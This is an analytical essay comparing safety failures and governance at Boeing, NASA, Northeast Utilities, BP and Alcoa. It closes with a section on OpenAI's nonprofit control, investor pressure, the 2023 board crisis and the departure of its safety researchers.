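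The best evidence about safety culture comes from Boeing's own 2016 survey of its authorised representatives, employees whom the FAA lets check the company's compliance on its behalf. Their job was to put the regulator's interests ahead of the schedule. Among those who replied, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. The survey predates both crashes, so hindsight cannot have affected the answers, but it does not show whether the pressure had grown since the merger.

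Some bad news did reach managers. In June 2018, Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the factory in Renton, Washington, wrote to the head of the 737 programme that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. He later testified that he told the manager the armed forces would halt production over concerns like his, and that the manager replied, "The military is not a profit-making organization." Boeing continued to raise production. If Pierson remembered the exchange accurately, a manager answered a request to stop work by citing profit. Investigators traced the crashes mainly to MCAS and false sensor readings, so the exchange does not explain them.

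Teal, the MAX's chief engineer, approved the 2016 redesign of MCAS without knowing that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or how the test pilot had fared. The engineers who designed the plane reported to the heads of their own units, and Teal said that "none of them worked for me but all of them worked for me". If he did not know these facts, the directors probably did not either.

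### The directors and the shareholders' money

Marsal's *Networks and Wings* summarises a study of the 38 people who served on Boeing's board from 1997 to 2020, with 11 to 13 serving at a time. Directors with technical backgrounds in industry gradually left, and between 2012 and 2014 they almost disappeared. Former finance chiefs, bankers and cost-cutting specialists replaced them, along with a growing number of former politicians, ambassadors and military officers. For much of the period, the chief executive also chaired the board. Marsal argues that such a uniform group disagreed too little, and that engineers who had doubts about the MAX had nobody on the board to speak for them.

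Those years coincide with important design work on the MAX, but the study covers one company and has no comparison group, so it cannot show that a board with more engineers would have asked about MCAS. Having an engineer in charge did not guarantee safety. Condit, who led Boeing through the merger and the move to Chicago, was an engineer, and so was Dennis Muilenburg, the chief executive when Boeing made MCAS more powerful.

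The record of the directors' financial decisions is clearer. Catchpole (2020) reports in *The forces behind Boeing’s long descent* that Boeing had largely avoided buying back its shares before the merger, but made buybacks central to its strategy within a year afterward. From 2013, it spent $43.4 billion on buybacks, almost three times the $15.7 billion it spent on research and development for commercial aircraft. According to Marsal, the yearly dividend rose from $0.56 a share in 1997 to $8.19 in 2019. Executives' annual bonuses in the years around the crashes depended on cash flow, earnings per share and revenue.

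Many critics conclude that buybacks took money away from safety. The order of events makes this less straightforward.

| Year | The MAX | The board and the money |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Boeing launches the MAX and signs the Southwest contract | Buybacks suspended because of trouble with the 787 |
| 2012 | Boeing cuts 2,000 hours of avionics testing; the test pilot reacts too slowly | Technical experts almost absent from the board until 2014 |
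| 2013 | Managers reject the backup airspeed measure; Boeing settles the aircraft's configuration | Buybacks resume |
| 2016 | First flight; Boeing makes MCAS more powerful | Boeing commits to giving shareholders all its free cash flow; Muilenburg promises to double profit margins |
| 2018 | Lion Air crash | Board approves $20 billion of further buybacks, later shelved |
| 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines crash | Board creates a safety committee and dismisses Muilenburg |

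Buybacks were suspended when Boeing chose to update the 737, cut testing and promised to avoid simulator training, so the later payments to shareholders cannot have caused those decisions. Boeing could also have afforded the testing. It cut 2,000 hours in 2012 and considered cutting another 11,000 hours of flight-test support and simulator work. At an assumed $500 an hour, all 13,000 hours would have cost $6.5 million, less than the company later spent on buybacks in an average half-day.

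Boeing was therefore unlike the companies in Cohn and Wardlaw's study, where injuries rose as cash ran short. Its managers treated small savings and single days as very important, though the company would soon have billions to spare. Stonecipher had wanted something like this. He told the *Chicago Tribune* in 2004 that he had meant to change the culture "so it's run like a business rather than a great engineering firm", because people invest to make money. That is good evidence of what a senior executive intended, but the evidence that his intention reached the engineers is weaker. The House committee's staff got it mainly from press reports and from current and former employees who had contacted them, and contented employees had less reason to do so.

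Investors influenced Boeing in a general way, and nobody has produced a message in which one asked the company to cut testing. Ken Herbert, an analyst who followed Boeing, told Catchpole that "Wall Street does not want to hear about new clean-sheet planes", meaning entirely new designs. Boeing's shares rose 15%, from $383 to $440, between early October 2018 and 1 March 2019, although the first crash happened in that period. Shareholders had good reason to care about a second crash, but most evidently did not expect one.

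An industry analyst estimated in 2011 that an entirely new aircraft would cost about $10 billion and new engines for the 737 about $3 billion. Boeing chose the new engines and later paid airlines $8.3 billion in compensation, more than the $7 billion difference. It also paid to settle criminal charges and restart production. Because Boeing itself bore heavy losses, the MAX fits better with managers responding to what they and their investors could measure than with the theory that companies neglect safety because other people bear the consequences.

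### The directors' duty of oversight

Shareholders sued the directors in Delaware over these losses. Delaware law requires directors to oversee the company's main risks, a duty known as the Caremark duty after a 1996 case. Directors can breach it by making no good-faith effort to set up a system that brings such risks to the board, or by having a system and consciously ignoring its warnings. Shareholders have to show bad faith, not just carelessness.

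Such claims almost always failed until 2019, when the Delaware Supreme Court let one proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Its board had no system for monitoring food safety. *Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the Boeing ruling of 7 September 2021 in a series of similar cases about product safety.

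The court based its ruling largely on gaps in the board's oversight of safety. No committee was responsible for aircraft safety, and safety was not a regular item on the agenda. The nearest thing to a safety committee was the audit committee. Larcker and Tayan add that employees' complaints went to a group of chief engineers with no direct line to the directors, and that one director said "safety was just a given". The judge, Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn, also held that the Lion Air crash was a warning the directors should have heeded.

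Zurn had to assume that the shareholders' allegations were true because she was deciding whether the case could proceed, and no trial followed. But the allegations drew on board papers that the shareholders had obtained through their right to inspect company records. The board almost certainly had no regular way of monitoring safety. It is less clear whether having one would have prevented the crashes. The test pilot's result had stayed several levels below the board, and at least four authorised representatives who knew of it did not tell the FAA. A committee that relied on managers' summaries might not have heard of it before the first crash. After that crash, directors who were already receiving safety reports would have found it easier to ask whether the aircraft should keep flying.

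The directors settled for $237.5 million according to JD Supra, a legal publisher, or $225 million according to Larcker and Tayan and to Marsal. The higher figure is probably correct, since it comes from a lawyers' account of the agreement. Insurers paid, so the directors paid nothing themselves. The money went to Boeing, on whose behalf the shareholders had sued, not to the victims' families. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety and to appoint an ombudsperson for its authorised representatives.

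OpenAI and Anthropic both operate through Delaware companies, so their directors have the same duty. That duty gives them good reason to put safety on the agenda and keep minutes, but much less reason to delay a release, because a board that hears a full report on a danger and decides in good faith to accept it will rarely be liable. Delaware courts have been more willing to apply the duty where a company had to follow safety laws, as Boeing and Blue Bell did, than where directors misjudged a business risk, so the directors of a lab that operates under few such laws would be harder to sue.

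### Airbus, the regulator and older problems

Competition explains the decision to build the 737 MAX better than the merger does. American Airlines, a longstanding Boeing customer, said it would buy hundreds of A320neos unless Boeing offered something comparable. Airbus took more than 1,200 orders for the A320neo in 2011. A new design would have taken Boeing five to nine years, compared with three to five for a modified 737, and Airbus would have gained customers in the meantime. Even an owner unconcerned with quarterly profits might therefore have chosen to modify the 737.

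Airbus, in which the French, German and Spanish governments together own about a quarter of the shares, also put new engines on an old aircraft. The A320 sits higher off the ground than the 737, so the engines fitted without a major redesign. The difference in the two aircraft's records is therefore weak evidence about the effect of ownership. Competition explains the hurry at Boeing, but it did not require anyone to leave MCAS out of the manual or withhold a test result from the regulator.

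The FAA let Boeing's employees do much of its work, and some critics blame the agency for this. Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* describes the practice as nearly universal among manufacturers, most of which have not had a comparable disaster. Delegation better explains why nobody stopped the mistake than why Boeing made it. It also let the company's deadlines influence people who were supposed to check its work. AI labs that rely on their own staff to judge whether a model is safe to release are exposed to the same problem, usually without an outside agency that must approve the result.

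The FAA also had cultural problems, although it has no shareholders. In a draft survey from 2020, 49% of responding employees in its safety organisation believed that safety concerns would not be addressed, and 34% said fear of retribution was one reason colleagues did not report them. Fear of speaking up can therefore exist in an organisation without investors, though industry still influenced the FAA, and many of the employees thought their leaders were too concerned with what companies wanted.

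Outsourcing is partly an alternative to the popular account and partly an element of it. Boeing's managers tried to save money on the 787, a larger airliner, by having suppliers develop critical parts. Catchpole reports that the plane flew three years late and $25 billion over budget. The consultant Scott Hamilton told him that this failure left Boeing unable to start another new aircraft in 2011. If Hamilton is right, financial pressure contributed to the MAX through a failed attempt to cut costs. This is an informed outsider's judgement, though, and Airbus's head start might have led Boeing to choose the MAX anyway.

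Boeing also had serious safety problems before it bought McDonnell Douglas. Two 737s crashed in 1991 and 1994, killing 157 people. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) eventually concluded that the rudder had probably jammed and moved the opposite way from the pilots' commands. Boeing had argued that a pilot might have been at fault in the 1994 crash. The rudder depended on a single power unit, a design from the supposed golden age of Boeing's engineers. In October 1997, only two months after the merger, Boeing had to halt 737 and 747 assembly for several weeks because it had raised production faster than its factories and suppliers could manage.

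Boeing therefore already had single points of failure and production pressure before the 1997 merger. The merger may have made them harder to resist by giving more authority to people who thought first about costs. No one measured Boeing's safety culture before and after the merger, so the size of any change is unknown.

### What changed after 2019

The board created a permanent committee on aerospace safety in August 2019. Boeing also set up a safety group within management, made engineers across the company report to the chief engineer instead of their division heads, and opened its anonymous reporting system to suppliers. The chief engineer now had to review all safety reports. These changes addressed specific failures in the history of the MAX. For example, Teal's successors would be in the same chain of command as their engineers.

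The reforms had less effect on the rest of the company. In 2024, a panel of engineering experts and labour representatives, which Congress had ordered the FAA to appoint, reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and other staff. It also found that safety training was inadequate, that pilots were too little involved in design, and that Boeing had not properly put its safety culture into practice. The panel examined how Boeing was working in 2023, about four years after the reforms, so its findings are better evidence about the reforms than about the causes of the MAX's failure, although Larcker and Tayan present them as causes.

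The door plug had blown out a few weeks earlier. Boeing's workers had opened it at the Renton factory in September 2023 so that Spirit's staff could repair damaged rivets, and someone had closed it without replacing the four bolts that held it in place. Nobody had recorded the removal, so no inspector knew to check. In June 2025, the NTSB concluded that Boeing had failed to give factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. Workers told investigators they felt pressure to work too fast and were given jobs they were not qualified for. The NTSB also criticised the FAA for not acting on repeated problems with Boeing's records of removed parts.

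Repeated failures to record removed parts are the kind of problem a safety committee could have asked about, and this one had existed for more than four years. A board committee cannot check individual bolts, though, and the loss of experienced workers during the pandemic would have strained any factory. Boeing might have had more accidents without the committee, but one company's record cannot show whether it would have.

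Boeing changed its pay incentives more slowly than its organisational structure. In March 2024, it announced that safety and quality would determine 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft division. Until then, financial results had determined 75%.

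## Four organisations that test the Boeing explanation

Boeing had demanding shareholders and a weak safety function, and two of its aircraft crashed. We cannot tell from this case alone whether shareholder pressure, the weak safety function, or both mattered, because they were present together. People also study Boeing because it failed. Nearly every large manufacturer has shareholders, so their presence at a company that had a disaster is weak evidence that they contributed to it.

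Cases where investor pressure and poor safety did not occur together are more useful. NASA lost two space shuttles although it had no shareholders, while the aluminium company Alcoa, which had many, cut its injury rate by about 90%. The electricity company Northeast Utilities and the oil company BP, both listed, show how a board can fail to stop cost-cutting. Because the outcomes of all four were known when they were chosen, they cannot show how often investor pressure leads to accidents, but they can rule out some simple explanations.

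### NASA: deadlines without shareholders

The shuttle Columbia broke up over Texas on 1 February 2003, killing its crew of seven. Sixteen days earlier, during the launch, a piece of foam insulation had fallen off the fuel tank and hit the left wing.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) traces the accident partly to money. The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade, compared with 13% for NASA as a whole. The programme's workforce, including contractors, fell from 30,091 in 1993 to 17,462 in 2002. In 1994, the White House budget office insisted that NASA pay for any overspending on the International Space Station out of its human spaceflight budget, and the shuttle was the only other large programme in that budget.

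NASA also had a deadline. The space station was late and over budget, and managers hoped to regain the confidence of the White House and Congress by launching a section called Node 2 on 19 February 2004. The date was realistic when they chose it in 2001, but by late summer 2002, delays had left them less than 16 months to launch ten flights. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date, much like the clock in Boeing's conference room. To recover lost days, managers reduced some testing, ran more tasks in parallel and had people work through the winter holidays. Senior managers told the investigators there was no undue pressure. Staff disagreed, and the investigators concluded that the evidence supported the staff.

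Congress and the White House controlled NASA's next budget, although they did not seek a profit from the shuttle. NASA's leaders promised them a visible milestone and then protected it, much as a start-up's founders might do with investors before a funding round.

NASA's safety staff were poorly placed to resist this pressure. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) rejected the claim by NASA's managers that any employee could stop an operation at the first sign of a problem. Each programme bought safety services from NASA's centres, so the safety staff relied on funding from the managers they were checking. The shuttle's programme manager had a safety staff of one. Another official held safety roles for the programme, the Johnson Space Center and headquarters, and was expected to assess his own work independently. The commission on the 1986 Challenger accident had recommended an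 independent safety office with direct authority across the agency, but NASA created the office without giving it that authority.

### How a fault becomes normal

NASA's engineers had known about the foam for years. The shuttle's design required that the tank shed no debris, yet debris hit the shuttle on every flight. In October 2002, a large piece of foam damaged part of a booster rocket. Managers classified this as less serious than earlier losses of foam from the same place, and set a deadline after the next launch for dealing with it. They then postponed the deadline until after Columbia's flight.

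The sociologist Diane Vaughan calls this process the normalisation of deviance, in which people repeatedly accept a departure from the design until they no longer see it as one. Vaughan's *System Effects* describes how this happened at NASA. Engineers analysed the first anomaly and decided that the shuttle could tolerate it. That decision became a precedent, so they treated later anomalies of the same kind as evidence that the shuttle was behaving as expected. A good flight often followed a bad one, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. When damage exceeded anything seen before, engineers judged the circumstances too unusual to recur.

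Vaughan developed the idea by studying Challenger, which broke up after hot gas escaped through rubber seals in a booster. She had expected to find managers who knowingly gambled with lives. According to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, she found something "completely different" in the original documents: managers had consistently followed NASA's own procedures. Someone investigating investors' influence may therefore find no order to cut corners, even where pressure has changed what people regard as safe. Rasmussen's account of drift is similar, but Vaughan explains better why experts can stop seeing a problem they are looking directly at.

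Vaughan also describes "structural secrecy", in which an organisation's structure keeps people from seeing how serious a problem is, even though nobody conceals anything. NASA's reviews before each launch were open and adversarial, but senior reviewers relied on analysis from the project teams that had already accepted the risk. The safety staff could not run their own tests.

The Columbia investigation does not independently confirm Vaughan's theory, because she worked on the investigators' staff and their report uses her ideas. The theory is also easier to apply after an accident. Engineers in every complex organisation accept some anomalies, usually without harm, and nobody has counted how often.

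Shareholders also had some financial interest in the shuttle programme. From 1996, its main contractor was United Space Alliance, which two aerospace companies owned equally. The contractor kept 35% of any cost savings, but had to meet safety conditions before it could earn performance fees. Boeing acquired one of the two stakes that December. But NASA's own managers classified the foam as an acceptable risk, set the deadline for Node 2 and decided when to launch. Before the Challenger disaster, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the private company that made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle launched at 36°F.

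The US Navy provides a better comparison than any company, because it has the same owner as NASA. After losing the submarine Thresher in 1963, it set up SUBSAFE, a programme to prevent flooding. Managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a SUBSAFE requirement without the approval of separate technical and compliance organisations. NASA gave its technical experts no such veto. The Columbia investigators found SUBSAFE relatively immune to budget pressure. They also noted that the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, which divides authority in a similar way, had run for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Submarines and shuttles differ too much for a fair comparison, and the Navy had less budget pressure to resist. Still, government ownership did not determine how either organisation treated safety.

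### Northeast Utilities: a strategy the board did not stop

Northeast Utilities owned all or most of three reactors at Millstone in Connecticut. In the mid-1980s, its managers set out to become the lowest-cost supplier, a strategy then fashionable among management consultants. *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, by MacAvoy and Rosenthal, describes how the managers kept to this strategy for a decade despite intense resistance from employees, regulators and the public. They largely met their cost targets, but the risk grew that the nuclear regulator, the NRC, would declare the plants unsafe. The board did not restrain the managers, even though a shutdown could make the shares worthless.

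The three reactors shut down between November 1995 and March 1996. In January 1996, the NRC put Millstone on its watch list of troubled plants. It later made safety culture, in effect, a condition of restarting the reactors. Independent teams had to review the plants' design and how the company handled employees' concerns, and the commissioners would then vote on each restart.

Northeast Utilities' *1997 Annual Report* shows that the company spent $260 million on replacement electricity in 1996 and $340 million in 1997, when all three reactors were idle throughout the year. It spent another $403 million in 1996 and $566 million in 1997 on operating and maintaining the plants. Earnings fell from $2.24 a share in 1995 to one cent in 1996 and a loss of $1.05 in 1997, and the company suspended its dividend. A year later, Northeast Utilities reported that it had restarted the third reactor after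 27 months and permanently retired the first.

Two of its subsidiaries also pleaded guilty to 25 felony counts, including false statements to the regulator about trainee operators' qualifications. Nuclear Engineering International called the resulting $10 million fine a record. The fine equalled the cost of about eleven days of replacement power in 1997, so the shutdown cost far more.

MacAvoy and Rosenthal argue that the strategy served managers rather than investors. Managers had little to lose from a shutdown, while shareholders, customers and the public had a great deal to lose. A board that had represented its shareholders better would therefore have demanded more caution, contrary to the usual account of investor pressure. But shareholders also gained from the strategy for a time. Their book on the case, *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* (Princeton University Press), describes how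 earnings, the share price and executives' pay all improved while operational failures became more severe. Investors rewarded the savings for years because they either did not see the deterioration or did not expect the regulator to act on it.

An article in Nuclear Engineering International about Millstone's recovery quotes a flat denial that cost-cutting was to blame. Bruce Kenyon, brought in to run the company's nuclear business, found low standards, poorly maintained equipment and a badly damaged relationship between staff and managers. Those findings are consistent with either cost-cutting or bad leadership, since bad leaders can neglect a plant even on a generous budget. New leaders also have some reason to blame their predecessors' management rather than the budget they now have to work within.

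The case also complicates the earlier finding that reactors ran at least as safely after they were sold to profit-seeking owners. Northeast Utilities was still a traditional utility charging regulated prices when Millstone declined. A shutdown was just as expensive for it as for a profit-seeking owner, but its managers did not change their behaviour until the NRC imposed one.

### BP: a good record on the wrong kind of accident

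On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid overflowed through an old vent stack and exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. BP had acquired the refinery in its merger with Amoco at the end of 1998, and then told its refineries to cut fixed costs by 25%. The US Chemical Safety Board concluded that cost-cutting and production pressure from BP's senior executives had weakened the plant's safeguards.

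In 2004, the refinery's rate of recorded injuries, the measure BP's managers watched most closely, was the lowest in its history and about a third of the average for American refineries. Three workers died there in separate accidents that year.

BP asked a panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine its five American refineries. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence of good process safety, which means controlling the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. Gloves and handrails prevent many personal injuries without fixing the corroded pipes or broken level gauges that can cause these larger accidents.

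Routine injuries can fall while the risk of a disaster rises. Suppose a safety campaign at a refinery cuts routine injuries from 30 a year to 20, while neglected maintenance triples the yearly chance of an explosion that would hurt 200 people, from 1% to 3%. Expected injuries fall from 32 to 26 a year, so even a correct forecast of total injuries would show an improvement. In 97 years out of 100, there would be no explosion, and managers would see only the 20 routine injuries.

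The panel found that BP had not always provided the resources that process safety needed, but it did not find enough evidence to say whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money from safety. It also found that the directors had monitored process safety through what managers chose to present to them. It recommended an independent monitor who would report to the board, and BP agreed. In April 2010, the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a BP well in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Executives from BP and Transocean, the rig's owner, were on board that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept someone off work.

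BP's experience limits what we can infer about disasters from studies of workplace injuries. If injuries fall after a private equity buyout, the new owners may be managing every hazard better, or only the ones they count. AI labs could likewise improve a figure that is easy to track, such as how often a model refuses plainly harmful requests, without managing other hazards better.

### Alcoa: a listed company that put safety first

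Paul O'Neill became chief executive of Alcoa in 1987 and told investors at their first meeting that worker safety would be his top priority. At least one adviser told clients to sell the stock. O'Neill required each business unit head to report every injury to him within a day, with a plan to prevent another. Workers gained the authority to stop a production line when the pace became too fast.

Alcoa reported that injuries keeping a worker off the job for at least a day fell from 1.86 per 100 workers a year to about 0.2 by 2000. Injury rates were falling throughout American industry in the 1990s, and companies can lower this measure by giving injured people light duties instead of time off, but neither is likely to explain a drop of nearly 90%. Alcoa's annual profit also grew about fivefold. Some of that growth came from acquisitions, so it does not prove that safety increased profit, but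 shareholders evidently did not force O'Neill to choose between the two.

A shareholder once pushed Alcoa towards greater safety. At the 1996 annual meeting, a Benedictine nun whose order owned stock raised concerns about conditions at a plant in Mexico. O'Neill investigated and learned that fumes had made workers ill and that the executive in charge had not told headquarters. He dismissed the executive, despite the success of the business the executive ran.

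Alcoa's injury figures are weak evidence about rare disasters, for the same reason that BP's were. O'Neill's methods may be slightly more relevant. Requiring bad news to reach the top within a day, and punishing an executive for withholding it, would help with any hazard that someone had noticed. They would have helped less at NASA, where everyone knew about the foam and had agreed that it was safe.

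### What remains of the Boeing explanation

| | Owner | Pressure | Who could stop work | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA | US government | Shrinking budget, fixed launch date | Programme managers; safety staff depended on them for funding | Columbia lost, seven dead |
| Northeast Utilities | Public shareholders | Managers' low-cost strategy | Managers, until the regulator stepped in | Long shutdowns, heavy losses, no nuclear accident |
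| BP (Texas City) | Public shareholders | Cuts in fixed costs | Site managers, who also had cost targets | Few minor injuries, then 15 dead |
| Alcoa | Public shareholders | Ordinary market pressure | Workers on the line, backed by the chief executive | Lost-time injuries down about 90% |

Budget and deadline pressure can weaken safety even in an organisation without shareholders, and having shareholders is not enough to cause the damage. The popular account of Boeing is therefore too simple if it treats shareholders as the essential cause, and turning a lab into a nonprofit would not by itself remove the danger. In the three organisations that failed, people responsible for cost or schedule could overrule or ignore those who worried about safety, but at Alcoa they could not.

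The evidence for the second point is weaker for disasters, because Alcoa showed only that it could reduce routine injuries. Its safety protections also depended on O'Neill, whom the directors could have replaced with someone who cared less. In the Navy, a programme manager who wants to waive a SUBSAFE requirement needs the consent of people outside the programme, whoever is in charge.

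## OpenAI: nonprofit control under investor pressure

In the Navy, people outside a submarine programme can refuse a SUBSAFE waiver no matter how much money the waiver would save. OpenAI's founders wanted a similar check on their whole organisation, so they gave control to a nonprofit board that would not answer to investors. OpenAI has restructured that arrangement twice, in 2019 and in 2025, mainly to raise more money.

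### From a charity to a capped-profit company

OpenAI's founding mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". At first, the nonprofit's directors chose their own successors, and donors had no vote. Elon Musk, a co-founder who gave an estimated $38 million to $44 million, left the board in 2018.

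Musk later sued OpenAI and Microsoft, accusing them of betraying the charity. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late, and the judge agreed, according to Fortune (2026). No court decided whether his accusation was true, but the trial produced memos, text messages and sworn testimony about OpenAI's dealings with its largest investor. Altman testified that a for-profit structure had been the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios, *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026).

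In 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control and offered investors and employees stakes in it. OpenAI capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes in the subsidiary, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors could not remove directors.

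Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, according to Quartz (2026). It obtained a licence to OpenAI's technology and a right, shared with the other investors, to approve some transactions. Lopatto and Field (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, wrote that Microsoft paid more money for less control than Musk had wanted.

Microsoft also came to depend on OpenAI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the company could not build two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams. GeekWire, a technology news site, also describes a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board that projected a return of $92 billion on $13 billion invested. A footnote showed a 20% annual increase starting in 2025, which would double the figure in about four years. Such a high limit on returns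 is unlikely to have weakened Microsoft's interest in OpenAI's growth.

### The dismissal and return of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. They had full formal power to do so, and no court overruled them. Confino (2023) pointed out that the board did not answer to shareholders, so even Microsoft could not tell it what to do. Altman nevertheless returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him resigned, according to Courthouse News.

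Microsoft's offer to hire Altman and his colleagues is well known, but the trial showed that the company also had a say in who replaced the directors. In a 21 November text thread described by GeekWire, Altman discussed candidates with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives. Nadella objected to Diane Greene, who had run Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman then proposed a board of Bret Taylor, Larry Summers and Adam D'Angelo, and asked whether the Microsoft executives could accept it.

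Microsoft could evidently object to candidates for OpenAI's board but not choose its members. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Summers "too risky a proposition", but Summers got the seat. The American Bazaar reports that Microsoft suggested 13 or 14 candidates and that OpenAI initially chose none of them, although one of Nadella's suggestions, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, joined later. Nadella testified that the board could have ignored his advice and that Altman had started the discussions.

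Microsoft's objections concerned commercial rivals. When Musk's lawyer asked why none of Nadella's candidates came from a safety background, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem. He wanted a board mature enough to make sure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up". Whether or not anyone intended it, the crisis left the board knowing less about the risks it was supposed to oversee. The directors who left included Ilya Sutskever, who was leading OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, and Helen Toner, who worked on AI policy at Georgetown University. *3 problems with the new OpenAI board* (MacLellan, 2023) quoted an adviser to boards who thought the new directors needed colleagues with a deeper understanding of AI. None of the directors after the crisis had done research on AI safety until Zico Kolter joined in August 2024, almost nine months later.

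Employees had their own financial reasons to want Altman back. The investment firm Thrive Capital was preparing to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his dismissal put the sale in doubt. The sums could be large. Lopatto and Field report that Josh Achiam, who joined in 2017 as a safety researcher, has sold more than $10 million of shares and still owns millions of dollars' worth. But money may not have been the main motive of those who threatened to resign.

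The directors had serious complaints about Altman, but they gave employees and investors reason for anger by explaining so little. Lopatto (2026) reports that Toner testified about a "pattern of behavior" involving honesty and candour, and said she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. Sutskever had been weighing concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Yet the board told employees almost nothing beyond its first statement, and Nadella said he never got a specific explanation. Sutskever soon signed the employees' letter.

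The employees' threat to leave was probably decisive, because without staff the board would have had little left to control. Microsoft made the threat easy to carry out, and employees joined it more readily because the directors said so little about their decision. A better explanation might have kept some employees on the board's side, but they would still have had to be willing to give up a great deal of money.

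A conflict between safety and profit does not fully explain the dismissal. Stokel-Walker notes that an independent review attributed it to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about safety. The law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for the new board, and OpenAI published only a summary, in March 2024. But trust and safety are hard to separate here, because Toner said in a 2024 podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. At the trial, she testified that the board was often poorly informed and that Altman did not seem motivated to help it oversee the company. If so, OpenAI's directors, like BP's, lacked information they needed for oversight.

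### Investors' deadlines for a new structure

Investors' influence is easiest to document in OpenAI's next two funding rounds. In October 2024, OpenAI raised $6.6 billion at a $157 billion valuation from investors who could ask for their money back if the company did not restructure within two years. In March 2025, the Japanese company SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion, but could cut it to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year. Together, these terms made $26.6 billion depend on a change in the company's legal form.

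OpenAI's first restructuring plan, announced in December 2024, would have turned its business into an independent public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would have kept a minority stake and a programme of charitable work, but no special control over the business. In its letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI presented the changes as a response to competition from companies pursuing private gain. It later said the restructuring would let it raise the capital its mission required.

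By then OpenAI had dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities. SoftBank still invested the full amount after the revised restructuring closed in October 2025. This suggests that investors cared more about owning ordinary shares with unlimited returns than about ending the nonprofit's control.

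OpenAI also needed Microsoft's agreement. The Decoder reports that Microsoft's claim to roughly 49% of OpenAI's profits complicated the plans until the two companies reached a provisional deal in September 2025. Nolan reported in *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake* (2025) that Microsoft received a 27% stake and access to OpenAI's technology, including any AGI, until 2032. Microsoft's previous licence had excluded AGI, which left the nonprofit free to keep such a system off the market.

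| Structure | Who could remove directors | What investors had |
|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit, 2015 | The nonprofit's own board | No investors; donors had no vote |
| Capped-profit company, 2019 | The nonprofit's own board | Capped returns and approval of some transactions |
| Plan of December 2024 | The company's shareholders | Uncapped returns and control of the board |
| Public benefit corporation, October 2025 | The foundation, or a two-thirds vote of shareholders | Uncapped returns and a limited power to remove directors |

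Shareholders have a new power to remove directors. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), from Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the restructuring, warns that they could use it against directors who care too much about the mission. But the power is narrow. Shareholders other than the foundation cannot remove more than a third of the directors in any twelve months, and the foundation appoints the replacements. If every share carried one vote and the foundation voted its original 26% against a removal, the other shareholders would need about 90% of the remaining shares, so Microsoft alone could block it.

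### The record on safety effort

In July 2023, six months after Microsoft's $10 billion investment, OpenAI created a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. That was a large commitment, but it would become a smaller share of OpenAI's total as the company added computing power. If the total tripled, the team's share would fall below 7%.

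The team lasted ten months. In May 2024, its leaders, Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within a day of each other, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that the team had struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that managers had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team never received anything close to 20%. Altman agreed with Leike that OpenAI had much more to do and said it was committed to doing it.

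Other safety researchers left that year. Daniel Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. Miles Brundage, who advised the company on its readiness for AGI, left in October, and OpenAI dissolved his AGI readiness team too. Resignations are ambiguous evidence, because researchers also leave for better jobs or after disagreements over strategy. But Leike and Kokotajlo publicly criticised the company's priorities when staying silent would have been easier.

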